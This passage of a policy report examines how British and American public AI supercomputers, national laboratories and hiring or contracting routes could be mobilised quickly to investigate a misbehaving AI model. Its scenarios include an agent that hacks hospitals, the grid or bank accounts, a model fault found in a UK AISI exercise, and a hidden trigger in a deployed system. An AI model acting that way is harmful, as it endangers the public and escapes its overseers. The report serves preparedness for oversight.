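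Stand-ins are more useful for preparing for a crisis than for responding to one. They contain no company secrets, so universities can work on them over open networks without negotiating a transfer. If Isambard-AI's operators let a visiting team practise on a very large open-weight model before a crisis, the team would soon learn which programs fail on Arm processors, how long the weights take to load and how much storage the work needs.

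## Could the UK's public AI supercomputers be turned over to a crisis?

The UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a set of publicly funded AI supercomputers that researchers and small companies can use for free. The government sets the rules on who gets time, so ministers could probably free part of it within a day or two of deciding to. A tenth of the largest machine would be enough for most investigations. It would be harder to persuade a company to put a secret model on a computer that hundreds of research teams share.

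### The machines

The University of Bristol runs the AIRR's main machine, Isambard-AI, at a science park outside the city. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) gives its cost as £225 million and its world rank as 15th. The University of Cambridge runs Dawn and the newer Zenith. Two more public machines should follow in 2028, though the one in Edinburgh is a general scientific supercomputer outside the AIRR.

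| Machine | Operator | AI chips | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol | 5,448 (Nvidia) | July 2025 |
| Dawn | University of Cambridge | 1,024 (Intel) | July 2025, after limited early access |
| Zenith | University of Cambridge | Number not public (AMD) | Launched June 2026 |
| New AIRR machine, £750 million | Government sought a host in summer 2026 | Several kinds | Early 2028, second part 2029/30 |
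| Edinburgh national supercomputer | University of Edinburgh | Not yet known | Early 2028 |

The chip counts come from the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Zenith's builders did not reveal its exact size at launch, according to BeBeez (2026), but each node has eight recent AMD chips, which together have enough memory to hold the weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model. The University of Cambridge's *Dawn* still lists the older machine as part of the AIRR, but UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research) now offers new users only Isambard-AI or Zenith.

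The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025) to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS. One exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations a second. Nine months later, Isambard-AI and Dawn had gained no chips, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament. Zenith has added some capacity since, but it cost £36 million, less than a sixth of the price of Isambard-AI.

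Most of the increase will therefore have to come from the £750 million Edinburgh machine and from rented cloud computing, for which UKRI has up to £250 million. A cloud pilot this summer was for about 20 small companies. The Edinburgh machine has been delayed from 2027 to the first quarter of 2028, according to EPCC (2026), the centre that will run it. If an AI crisis happened in 2027, the UK would have roughly the same public machines as it has now.

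### How researchers get time

An applicant registers on the AIRRPortal website and chooses a route. Gateway gives newcomers from universities, companies and other UK organisations up to 10,000 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one AI chip used for an hour). Rapid Access gives small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000. Both routes are always open, and recipients have three months to use their hours.

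Bigger projects have to wait for a call for applications. The latest, the UK government's *AI Open Access call*, offered up to 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million. The government's venture fund, Sovereign AI, has a separate supply of chip-hours and gives its start-ups up to 1 million each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

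A UKRI committee decides who gets time. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told Olson that assessors rank applications by quality and check them against government priorities. *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR Supercomputers*, a grant listing by Ben-Joseph, lists weekly reviews and a maximum wait of two weeks for Rapid Access. Gateway users can start as soon as UKRI approves them. The big call closed on 17 July, and its projects could start no earlier than 24 August, 38 days later.

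The UK's public AI supercomputers have little spare capacity. Isambard-AI runs at more than 90% of capacity, with a small buffer to prevent long queues, and applicants for some projects have asked for ten times the available time. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an official evaluation that counted 414 projects at 43 universities. The evaluators found that the AIRR had met demand in its first phase but that capacity was starting to limit it.

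### What UK AISI can already use

UK AISI does not have to apply for access as other users do. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* records that the government promised the institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access in 2023. DSIT went further in the roadmap and guaranteed the institute a dedicated share, which the institute allocates itself. Its staff could therefore pause routine tests and use that share for an incident the same day, without asking anyone.

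UK AISI's share of Isambard-AI is not public. Olson reports that about three quarters of the machine's time goes to academic research and roughly a quarter to companies. That leaves no obvious share for UK AISI, but the figures are rounded and may leave out the government's own use. The University of Bristol has 5%, according to *The Isambards* (Williams, 2025). If UK AISI also had 5%, it could run six copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model, each handling fifty long agent runs at once, and might not need to displace other users.

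Little is known about how the institute has used the machines. DSIT expected it to evaluate and red-team models on them. AI Tech Connect, a small news site, says the institute now runs tests of model behaviour on Isambard-AI, having previously relied on developers' own services and a small in-house cluster. That is plausible, but there is no public sign that Isambard-AI has ever held a frontier developer's secret weights.

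### Could ministers clear the machines?

One of the roadmap's principles for sharing out AIRR time is "acting fast in times of crisis", and DSIT gives public health threats and security scenarios as examples. This is the clearest public commitment to emergency use, but DSIT did not say who would declare the emergency, how much of a machine they could take or what would happen to the projects already running. The roadmap also dates from Keir Starmer's government, and Burnham's ministers are free to drop the principle.

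In a crisis, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which has taken over the AIRR from DSIT, would decide on the policy, UKRI would change the awards, and University of Bristol staff would clear Isambard-AI. The university would have little reason to resist, because the department controls most of the machine's time. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) states that the department will keep control of the access policy for the £750 million machine, whoever hosts it.

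Users probably could not do much to stop an order either. Their institutions have contracts with the university, but the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* exclude its liability for the system, so a team that lost a week would be unlikely to get compensation. The university's rules also make voluntary help awkward. The University of Bristol's *Acceptable Use* forbids any activity outside the project that was awarded the time, so a professor could not simply give spare hours to an investigator, who would need a separate award. A Gateway award might be enough at first, since 10,000 chip-hours would run one copy of the example model for more than nine days.

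Clearing the machine of existing jobs is the easy part. Operators tell the scheduling software not to start new jobs on certain nodes, then either stop the current jobs or let them finish. Many centres limit jobs to about a day, so even waiting would free most of the nodes within 24 hours. Large training runs normally save their progress at intervals, so stopping one would lose only the work done since the last save.

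The UK has some experience of turning research computers over to urgent work. In 2020 UKRI joined the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, an American-led group that gave pandemic researchers free supercomputer time. But experts reviewed those proposals over many months, so the case is weak evidence that Bristol could hand over several hundred chips at short notice. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* is closer to what an AI crisis would need. It invited short projects on Isambard-AI, including some in defence and national security, and promised rapid review by an independent panel.

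### What would a week of Isambard-AI provide?

Isambard-AI provides about 915,000 chip-hours a week. The table shows what investigators would get from part or all of the machine, again with fifty long runs on each copy of the example model. It assumes the machine is 90% busy. The lower figures for displaced research apply if investigators get the idle chips first, and the higher ones if they take busy and idle chips in proportion.

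| Share cleared for a week | AI chips | Chip-hours | Copies of the model | Chip-hours of research displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 544 | 91,000 | 12 | 0 to 82,000 |
| Half | 2,724 | 458,000 | 61 | 366,000 to 412,000 |
| All | 5,448 | 915,000 | 123 | 824,000 |

Twelve copies could complete about 72,000 runs of 100,000 tokens in a week, or 7,000 if hastily adapted software ran at a tenth of the expected speed. A few hundred runs would be plenty to study a fault as common as Claude Mythos 5's in the UK AISI exercise. Even at the slower speed, a fault that appeared once in a thousand runs would occur about seven times in a week.

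A tenth of the machine could also fully retrain one copy of the model while running four others. Clearing half the machine would make sense if several teams had to retrain copies at once, or if the government suspected several models. It is hard to think of an investigation that would need all of Isambard-AI. If one did, the developer would be a better source of computing power, since Anthropic can use more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a single data centre in Tennessee, according to Olson.

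Clearing a tenth would use up the buffer, so other users would wait longer even if nobody lost a running job. Clearing everything would stop about 618,000 chip-hours of academic work and 206,000 of company work, if the three-quarters split holds. Oxford researchers training AI to help design personalised cancer vaccines would have to wait, as would an Imperial College London team working on an early blood test for Alzheimer's disease. Few users could go elsewhere. In a May survey, 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they could not have done their work without the free access.

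Most projects could probably survive a week's delay. Those with only three months to use their hours would be harmed most, because UKRI extends Gateway projects only in exceptional circumstances and would have to treat the emergency as one to give them more time. The department could also rent replacement chips. At $3 per chip-hour, replacing a tenth of the machine would cost about $250,000, and replacing all of it would cost about $2.5 million. Projects that use health records might not be able to move to a commercial cloud, however.

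### Would a company send its weights to Bristol?

Isambard-AI already handles some sensitive material. The Imperial team is training its model on National Health Service data, and the University of Bristol's *Data Processing Terms* set out how the university and its users must treat personal data. But foreign spies would be more interested in the weights of a frontier model than in hospital scans.

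DSIT has set a higher standard for the host of the new machine. By December 2028 the host must have ISO 27001, an international certificate for managing information security, and Cyber Essentials Plus, a British check of basic defences. DSIT is also considering whether hosts can meet stricter requirements on access, monitoring, staff training and planning for cyber incidents. These measures would reassure a developer, but neither certificate permits a site to hold secret government material, so investigators would need a defence site if the evidence included a ministry's classified records.

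The University of Bristol's standard terms, which users accept when they first log in, would be a serious obstacle because the operator accepts no liability. No company is likely to hand over model weights worth billions of pounds on those terms. The government would have to negotiate a separate agreement and probably promise to cover losses from a theft.

Bristol would also have to separate part of the machine from the rest, with its own storage and logins, no internet connection and a short list of vetted administrators. It might be able to use the 168 chips from Isambard-AI's first phase, which opened about ten months before the main part, if staff can still isolate them. Those chips could run three copies of the example model, which would be enough to start an investigation without disturbing most users.

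Even a willing company might not be allowed to send its model. In June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models, Olson reports. A similar order during a crisis would probably keep American model weights out of Bristol, and might prevent UK AISI's staff from querying the models over the internet.

For now, Isambard-AI is more useful for work that does not need a company's secret weights, such as sorting through logs or studying an open-weight model that has caused an incident. Such incidents may become more common, since more companies are downloading and running cheap Chinese models themselves.

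DSIT's notice to possible hosts of the £750 million machine does not mention handing any of it over in an emergency. The government could still require this in the host's contract, and could also require a section of the machine that staff can cut off from the rest. Designing that section now would be much cheaper than rebuilding part of a working supercomputer after 2028.

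## What could the US National AI Research Resource supply in an emergency?

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers free computing time, data, AI models and technical support. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, started it as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR owns no supercomputer, so its staff match applicants with machines lent by agencies, universities and companies. In an AI crisis it could probably supply several hundred modern AI chips and the names of many researchers, but someone would have to bypass the normal application process, which can take months.

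### From pilot to permanent programme

The number of NAIRR users roughly doubled in a year, while the number of private partners hardly changed. By autumn 2025, NAIRR had served just over 400 research teams with the help of 28 private partners, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. A year later, NSF counted more than 800 projects and over 25 private partners.

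The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent (Government Executive, 2026). On 1 September NSF announced an operations center to run it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and the two have $35 million for five years, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). They will build a single website for users, coordinate the organizations that lend resources and take over work from the pilot. The money cannot buy computers or pay for research (Grantexec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*), so the center itself will add no capacity for an emergency.

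Congress has not yet put NAIRR into law. The House Science Committee approved a bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act, in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but Congress never passed it. The same committee approved Representative Obernolte's new version 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. If both chambers do not pass the NAIRR bill before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

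Obernolte is also working on a wider draft with Representative Lori Trahan. Roll Call reports that it would establish both NAIRR and CAISSI in law and override many state AI laws. That might bring NAIRR more attention, but a dispute over overriding state laws could also delay it.

The CREATE AI Act would make a modest difference in a crisis. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would let employees of federal agencies and FFRDCs use NAIRR if they had a "demonstrable mission-need". That would include staff at CAISSI and most national laboratories, who can already apply under the pilot's rules. NSF could also sell them time beyond the free allowance. The committee added a requirement that NAIRR's resources work together, which might help a team move an investigation from one machine to another. But the text does not mention emergencies,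 so NSF would have no duty to clear a machine for investigators.

### From application to first use

A researcher who wants computing time sends in a proposal of up to three pages. The pilot's staff set out the next steps in slides from January, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026):

1. At least two reviewers read the proposal. Reviews take place about once a month, and applicants should submit by the 15th.
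2. A committee with a member from every organisation that lends resources matches the successful proposals to machines. It may reduce the amount of time or offer a different machine.
3. Successful applicants hear within three months.
4. The machine's operator sets them up as users, which takes one to three weeks.

A CAISSI scientist who applied on 16 January, one day after the monthly deadline, might not get an answer until mid-April or start useful work until early May.

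Most applicants may get a decision sooner. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from 2024, gives the end of the month after the deadline as the typical time for a decision. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* describes a decision by the end of the same month. If all three documents were right when written, the wait has become longer as NAIRR has grown. There seem to be no public figures on how long applicants actually wait.

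NAIRR's start-up route is faster. Applicants fill in an online form and get a decision within two weeks, then can use a capped amount of computing on one machine for up to three months. Setting up an account usually takes another one to three weeks, so a team could still wait five weeks. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) also mentions an accelerated review for expansion awards but gives no timeline.

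NAIRR advertises no emergency route. Supercomputer centres often keep some time that their directors can award at their discretion, and a call to the centres in San Diego or Texas might get investigators onto a machine within days, but that would depend more on a director's goodwill than on NAIRR. A university team would also have to find other funding for wages, because NAIRR does not pay for the research itself.

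The openness rules could be a bigger obstacle than the wait. Researchers must publish their results, and NAIRR's website lists who has received time and for which project. Investigators might accept this publicity after an incident, but not while they were studying a flaw that criminals could use.

The company under investigation might also see the application. OpenAI and Anthropic both lend resources to NAIRR, and every lender has a member on the matching committee. Applicants can ask NAIRR to hide a proposal from private partners, but only if they request government-funded resources alone. An academic who did not know this might send a plan for investigating an OpenAI model to a committee that includes an OpenAI employee.

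### Government machines and company donations

The government has the most influence over the machines it pays for. Five of the government-funded machines listed by Dahan and colleagues have Nvidia H100 chips or the closely related Grace Hopper, the same family of chips that Isambard-AI uses. The last column of the table assumes 80 GB of memory per chip and fifty long runs on each copy of the 2-trillion-parameter example model.

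| Machine | Operator | AI chips | Copies of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 | 12 |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications, Illinois | 456 | 9 |
| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 | 2 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 | 1 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 | 1 |

The total of 1,360 chips is about a quarter of what Isambard-AI has. NAIRR's users get only part of that capacity, because NSF also gives out time on some of these machines through another programme. There are also about 900 older A100 chips, which would be good enough for sorting logs.

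Universities run all five machines, so the government could not simply take one over. NSF would have to ask the university, whose staff would have to stop other users' computing jobs. The staff would have good reason to agree, since NSF pays for much of their work. The national laboratories' main contribution in the slides is Argonne's AI testbed, which has unusual chips from four specialist makers. A frontier developer's software would probably need a lot of work to run on them.

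Company donations are less dependable. By January, Nvidia, Amazon and Google had paused their donated cloud computing, according to Dahan and colleagues, who give no reason. Microsoft, IBM and a smaller company, Voltage Park, were still offering theirs. Three of the largest donors paused in an ordinary month, so investigators should not count on the others when paying customers also want more computing. The CREATE AI Act would have NSF seek more donations but would not require donors to continue them.

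Some donations could also come from the company under investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers access to their models, which a university team could use to check whether a fault is easy to reproduce. But the company runs the service, so it could see the team's questions and might change or withdraw the model during the tests. Using Microsoft's cloud would raise similar doubts in an inquiry into OpenAI, which Microsoft partly owns. Donated access is more useful for checking whether other companies' models have the same fault.

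### NAIRR Secure

DOE and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lead NAIRR Secure, the part of the pilot for sensitive data, according to a copy of the pilot's home page on Wombatech. The known examples are medical. OpenMined's *One Year In* describes how Oak Ridge has used it to develop AI models that write cancer reports. The health data company Datavant has contributed software and staff time worth $2.6 million to link patient records without revealing patients' identities.

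If an AI agent broke into an American hospital's network, the logs might contain patients' records, and investigators would need somewhere to analyse them lawfully. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's experience would be useful, because it has used its CITADEL framework for such data since 2021, in projects for NIH and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

NAIRR Secure is much less suitable for running the agent itself. Rules for health data are mainly meant to stop people from reading files without permission, while a model that hacks might attack the computer it runs on. There is no public sign that NAIRR Secure has held a developer's secret weights or can take classified material. Security also varies between NAIRR machines, so investigators would have to check each one.

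### Could NAIRR find the experts?

NAIRR's staff could contact many researchers within a day. Bruch puts the total at about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states. Every research proposal names the team's members and describes their experience, so staff could search for people who have, for example, tested language models for hidden faults. Even without the staff's help, CAISI could start a search from the public list of projects.

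Most of these people would be unsuited to helping in an AI emergency. Many use AI to study something else, such as medical images or crops, though interpretability and security are among NAIRR's priorities. If one team in twenty studies how models go wrong, there would be 45 suitable teams, and if a third of those could release someone within a week, 15 would be available. Both fractions are guesses. NAIRR's staff could replace the first with an actual count in an afternoon by reading their files.

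NAIRR's volunteer reviewers might be a better place to start. The pilot relies on them to judge proposals, according to Granted AI, so they have seen many teams' plans and may know whose work is good. Some users also know each other from the pilot's annual meetings. *Bringing Together the NAIRR Pilot Community* describes the second, which NSF funded for March 2026. The operations center also plans a user forum, which could carry an appeal for help if the details were not secret.

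None of these people has agreed to answer such an appeal. Many could not join a classified inquiry, because most NAIRR machines are open to researchers of any nationality at American institutions.

The support staff may be more valuable in the first week than the users. They routinely get unfamiliar software running on these machines, which would be one of an investigation's hardest technical problems. But there are few of them. The operations center's $7 million a year would pay for 20 people at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, or perhaps somewhat more at university salaries, and the staff support 900 teams. The computing centers also have their own support staff.

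### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) is a blueprint for an emergency reserve of computers, based on the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, compared the idea to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, whose airlines agree in advance to lend aircraft to the military.

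Computer owners would sign standby agreements before any crisis, covering what they would lend and how the government would repay them. As an incentive, the reserve could pay for extra capacity, which the council put at about 20%, when an operator with federal funding installed a machine. Scientists would use the extra capacity in normal times. In return, the operator would promise a much larger share of the whole machine in an emergency.

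A small program office would write the rules for starting and ending an emergency, and a separate federal body would approve each activation. The office would also recruit volunteer experts and hold at least one exercise a year. The council estimated $2 million a year for the office and $2 million for software to link the machines. An agency that spent $100 million a year on computers would need another $20 million for the extra capacity.

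An extra 20% of NAIRR's five newest machines would be 272 chips. They could hold five copies of the example model and complete about 30,000 long runs a week, or 3,000 if the software ran slowly. That would be enough for many investigations even before the operators handed over anything else.

The council expected users to plan to put their data and code in the public domain, even though it recognised that a reserve only for open research would be inadequate for cybersecurity and protecting infrastructure. In this respect the blueprint fits an AI crisis less well, because investigators working with a company's weights would need an exemption.

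The government has set up a pilot office for the National Strategic Computing Reserve but has not built the reserve itself. In August 2024, the office and its parent programme sponsored a one-day discussion exercise for 20 experts, mostly from federal agencies. The scenarios were a huge gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and the eruption of Mount Rainier. Cohen and Patel (2024) wrote in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* that the reserve was "not yet an operational entity". The participants had not settled how serious a crisis should be to activate it, or whether it should mainly assist research or practical work such as planning evacuation routes.

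A workshop followed in March 2025. The SCI Institute at the University of Utah still described the reserve on its event page as something yet to be created. The office's page on the website of NITRD, the federal computing research programme, lists no activity since then. The members listed include DOE, NSF, NIH and the Defense Department but not NIST or CISA, although CISA submitted comments when the White House first asked for ideas.

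Cohen and Patel's most useful finding for an AI crisis is that agencies can solve the technical problems of sharing computers fairly quickly if they put in the effort, but getting legal permission can take months even during a crisis, and may need a new law or a presidential order. NSF could secure some of this permission in advance by adding emergency terms to its agreements with the five university centres. San Diego would be a natural place to start because its university took part in the 2024 exercise and now leads NAIRR's operations center.

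## How can a government task a laboratory or university quickly?

The fastest way to put American laboratory scientists to work on an AI incident is for DOE to order the work and pay for it. Any other agency needs DOE's consent and usually must pay the full cost. Hiring scientists one at a time normally takes three to six months, even under rules meant to be quick. British rules are somewhat looser, but in both countries the fastest routes depend mostly on officials finishing the paperwork before the incident.

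### When DOE gives the order

Contractors run 16 of the 17 national laboratories under management and operating contracts, in which DOE sets the work and pays for it. For work within a contract's scope, a contracting officer (an official who can commit the government to a contract) authorises the task and assigns money to it, without a competition or a new contract. There appears to be no public data on how long this takes, but a day or two seems realistic for a small task that the energy secretary wants done.

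The main limit is that Congress gives DOE money for particular purposes. An AI agent that attacked the power grid or gave out bomb designs would clearly be DOE's business, but if an agent emptied people's bank accounts, DOE's lawyers might object to spending fusion money on the investigation. CAISSI belongs to a different department and can only ask DOE for help.

### What the 2024 agreement permits

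The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), signed with Commerce that summer, covers joint evaluation of AI models, including companies' proprietary frontier models, and research on reducing risks. Laboratory staff can take part when DOE or the NNSA directs them to. DOE leads the nuclear and radiological tests, while Commerce leads unclassified work on several other threats, including loss of control, and negotiates with developers for access on behalf of both departments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks CAISI and the laboratories could build on the agreement to do more classified testing of chemical and biological risks.

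The agreement would be a weak tool in an emergency. It is not legally binding, and it provides no money or staff. If Commerce asks for time on a supercomputer, DOE promises only its "best effort within existing processes", which presumably include the usual queues. Before the departments share a company's secrets, their lawyers may have to negotiate a further agreement. The text does not mention incidents or emergencies.

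Under the agreement, each department pays its own costs, which could still help CAISSI a good deal. If DOE sent ten Livermore scientists to join an investigation, CAISSI would not have to pay for them. But DOE could recall them after a week, and either department can leave the agreement with 30 days' notice. Otherwise it runs until August 2029. It refers to an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has revoked, but its legal authority comes from acts of Congress, so it is probably still valid.

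### Buying a laboratory's time

If DOE will not pay, another agency can become the laboratory's customer through a Strategic Partnership Project, formerly called Work for Others. *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of Work Performed for Non-DOE Entities* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, counted more than 6,500 such projects in the 2012 financial year, at a total cost of $2.1 billion. The average of about $330,000 per project might pay for a small investigation. Federal agencies sponsored 88% of the work, and most of that was for the Defense Department.

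The current rules are in the Department of Energy's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), an order issued in August. For a new project, the steps are roughly as follows:

1. The agency and the laboratory agree on the work and its estimated cost.
2. The agency confirms in writing that it has the legal authority to order the work and has followed the rules on competition. It also confirms that, as far as it knows, the laboratory will not be competing directly with private companies.
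3. A DOE official certifies that the work suits the laboratory's mission, will not harm DOE's own programmes there, will not compete directly with private companies and will not burden DOE later.
4. DOE's contracting officer accepts the agreement and adds the work and the money to the laboratory's contract.

A contract clause reproduced by FindLaw forbids a laboratory's contractor to sign such an agreement before DOE approves it. GAO explains that work for another federal agency also cannot begin until that agency has certified that it has the money.

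Two of the conditions could cause trouble in an AI crisis. Companies such as Scale AI already test models, so a strict contracting officer might ask why CAISSI did not hire one of them. That question is easy to answer if the inquiry involves nuclear secrets, but harder if it involves an ordinary coding agent. Outside work also must not interfere with DOE's own work, a principle that its *Strategic Partnership Projects Policy in the Office of Science* traces to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A laboratory whose AI specialists are all busy with the Genesis Mission would have a good reason to refuse.

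### How long does approval take?

DOE's August order sets no deadline for approval. DOE commissioned a study of approval times in 2009, and the NNSA commissioned another in 2011. GAO mentions both studies but not their results. More recently, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a working group to propose faster procedures and new timelines, according to ExecutiveGov's *Chris Wright Reforms DOE Permitting Rules for National Labs*.

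The August order offers a shortcut called the master scope of work. DOE approves a broad type of work in advance, and the laboratory then decides whether each new project fits it. The contracting officer still has to add the money but doesn't have to approve each project. Classified work can use the shortcut only if a DOE security official specifically agrees. The order also encourages umbrella agreements, which settle the general terms with a customer once. If CAISSI had both in place at Livermore, it would need to provide little more than the money and a description of the task, and work might start within days.

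### The full bill

The Department of Energy (DOE) defines these projects as fully reimbursed work. The customer pays for labour, materials and overheads, plus an administrative charge that DOE can waive. Federal law caps the charge at 3%, according to DOE's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026).

At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, ten scientists would cost about $300,000 for a month, including the charge. CAISSI could probably pay for that from its own budget. A hundred scientists for three months would cost about $9 million, excluding computing, which is nine-tenths of what Congress gave the center for the 2026 financial year. Laboratory staff may well cost more than IFP's figure. For a team that large, CAISSI would need a contribution from DOE or emergency money.

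A hurried estimate might also be wrong. GAO found in 2013 that 12 of the 17 laboratories had few or no written procedures for drawing up project budgets or charging costs to customers. Auditors estimated that Lawrence Berkeley laboratory had failed to recover $400,000 from its customers, though DOE disputed this. Other reviews found that some customers had paid too much. The laboratories may have improved since then.

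### Homeland Security's better terms

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has a stronger claim on the laboratories than Commerce has. By law, the laboratories do DHS's work on an equal basis with the Department of Energy's (DOE's) own, so a laboratory cannot refuse simply because the work would disrupt a DOE programme. DHS and DOE have also had a master agreement since 2008. DOE's *Reimbursable Work for the Department of Homeland Security* (2026) still requires DHS to submit a proposal, get a contracting officer's approval and pay all the costs.

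CISA is part of DHS, so it could commission work from the laboratories when an AI system attacks a hospital or a water company, with CAISI advising on the model. CSET considers DHS the natural leader of preparations for AI emergencies because it has experience with disasters and links to the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure. DHS's access to the laboratories is another reason for it to lead, though CSET thinks it needs more AI expertise.

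### Agreements with a developer or a foreign government

A laboratory can also sign a CRADA, but at least one partner from outside the federal government must contribute resources such as money, staff or equipment. An AI developer can be that partner, but CAISSI cannot because it is part of the federal government. For example, OpenAI might supply a model's weights and a few engineers, and Los Alamos might supply a secure machine and its own scientists.

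Sandia has tried using a master scope of work to approve low-risk CRADAs, and completed 78% of them in 30 days or less, according to the trade magazine R&D World. This is the best public figure for how quickly a laboratory can sign an agreement. An inquiry into a model that breaks into other systems would hardly count as low-risk, though, so DOE would probably review it separately. The developer would also help set the terms of an investigation into its own product. A CRADA is therefore better suited to working with a willing company to fix a fault than to deciding whether the company was to blame.

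UK AISI could hire an American laboratory too, since the Department of Energy (DOE) accepts foreign governments as customers. DOE's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) requires the department to review a project if it is risky or falls outside a scope the department has already approved. In 2013, non-federal customers had to pay 60 days' costs in advance.

### Bringing in individual scientists

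Sometimes a government needs a particular person more than an institution. LawAI found that even the fastest ways for a federal agency to hire an outside expert routinely take three to six months.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, non-profits and FFRDCs lend staff to an agency. The person must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days. The agency and the lender sign an agreement for up to two years, which they can extend once. They can split the salary however they like, and a university could pay all of it. Borrowed staff can lead a project and can be called in as needed, but they cannot supervise federal employees.

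These staff loans usually take three to six months to arrange and sometimes a year. Much of the delay is administrative, and LawAI thinks lawyers could negotiate a first agreement in days, or in about two weeks if many institutions were signing at once. The lender's ability to end the loan at any time is a bigger weakness. A university might want its best security researcher back during a crisis, and one academic told LawAI that getting leave for such work can be hard even in ordinary times.

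This route also works for most national laboratories because they are FFRDCs, and it is not subject to DOE's order on partnership projects. If CAISSI needed only one Sandia specialist, a loan might be simpler than a project.

Agencies can also appoint experts and consultants from anywhere, including companies. Appointees can work for the agency unpaid while drawing their normal salary from an outside employer. If an agency chose to pay them, it could offer at most about $163,000 a year in 2025. But the rules forbid experts and consultants to do the work of regular employees or fill in during staff shortages. CAISI's employees already test models, so its lawyers might object to appointing ten more people to do the same. The agency could more easily justify appointing someone to do what its staff cannot, such as searching a model's weights for a hidden trigger.

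Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal federal hiring rules, avoids that problem. Under its exception for a "critical hiring need", an agency can hire almost anyone for 30 days and extend the job by another 30 if the work is essential. LawAI thinks an agency could conceivably do this within days or a couple of weeks, which would make it the fastest hiring route. Another exception lets agencies hire university teachers for up to 130 working days a year. The government must pay the salary in both cases. If neither exception fits, the government's personnel office can create a new one without asking Congress.

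An agency can make many of these recruits special government employees if it expects them to work no more than 130 days in a year. This status lets them keep an outside salary on the days they work for the government, and eases some of the rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules are hardest on company staff who own shares in their employer, which is one reason to call laboratories and universities first. But MIT warns its staff that if they are closely involved in a matter as special government employees, they cannot work on the same matter when they return. A professor might therefore hesitate to investigate a model they also study in their research.

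### Contracts and rapid grants

An agency that needs help quickly can also buy it from a company, a non-profit or a university. Choosing a supplier under the normal rules can take up to two years. If a contracting officer finds "unusual and compelling urgency", the agency can skip full competition and the public notice, and a rival's protest does not automatically stop the work. The president does not have to declare an emergency first. However, under federal law poor planning does not justify avoiding competition, so an agency that had seen AI incidents accumulate all year might have to explain why it did not arrange help earlier.

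Standing contracts avoid this difficulty. The agency chooses several suppliers in advance without fixing how much it will buy, then sends them task orders as needs arise. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) buys much of its disaster help this way. Experts told LawAI that an order takes a few weeks, or one to two months at worst, but setting up the contract generally takes several months or more. The government already has one such contract that covers AI, Alliant 2, but it seems designed for modernising office systems, so its suppliers may know little about why a frontier model misbehaves.

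Some agencies can use other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules. The government used them heavily to develop vaccines and treatments for COVID-19. Congress has given this power to the Defense Department, DOE, DHS and a few others, but not to Commerce. The agreements are meant for research and prototypes, so an agency could use one to build a new tool for examining models but probably not just to hire investigators. They can take longer than an ordinary contract because the two sides negotiate every term. DOE has little practice with them. The EFI Foundation's *Untapped Benefits of DOE's Other Transaction Authority* (2026) counts 19 among 16,666 awards since fiscal year 2017.

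NSF's RAPID grants fund research that cannot wait, such as collecting data after an earthquake. NSF staff can approve a short proposal without outside reviewers, often within weeks, and the usual limit has been $200,000 for one year. NSF made many of these grants during the COVID-19 pandemic. However, a grant supports the researcher's own project, so an official could not redirect the team daily as the evidence changed. RAPID grants are therefore better suited to having five universities test whether other models share a fault than to staffing an inquiry that depends on secret logs.

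### What contractors may not decide

Federal rules reserve "inherently governmental" decisions for officials. Contractors, including most laboratory scientists, can gather evidence, run tests, give advice and carry out a fix, but they cannot direct federal employees or make choices that require the government's own judgment. If a Sandia team concluded that a grid operator's AI system had a hidden trigger, it could recommend switching the system off, but an official would have to decide whether to order the shutdown.

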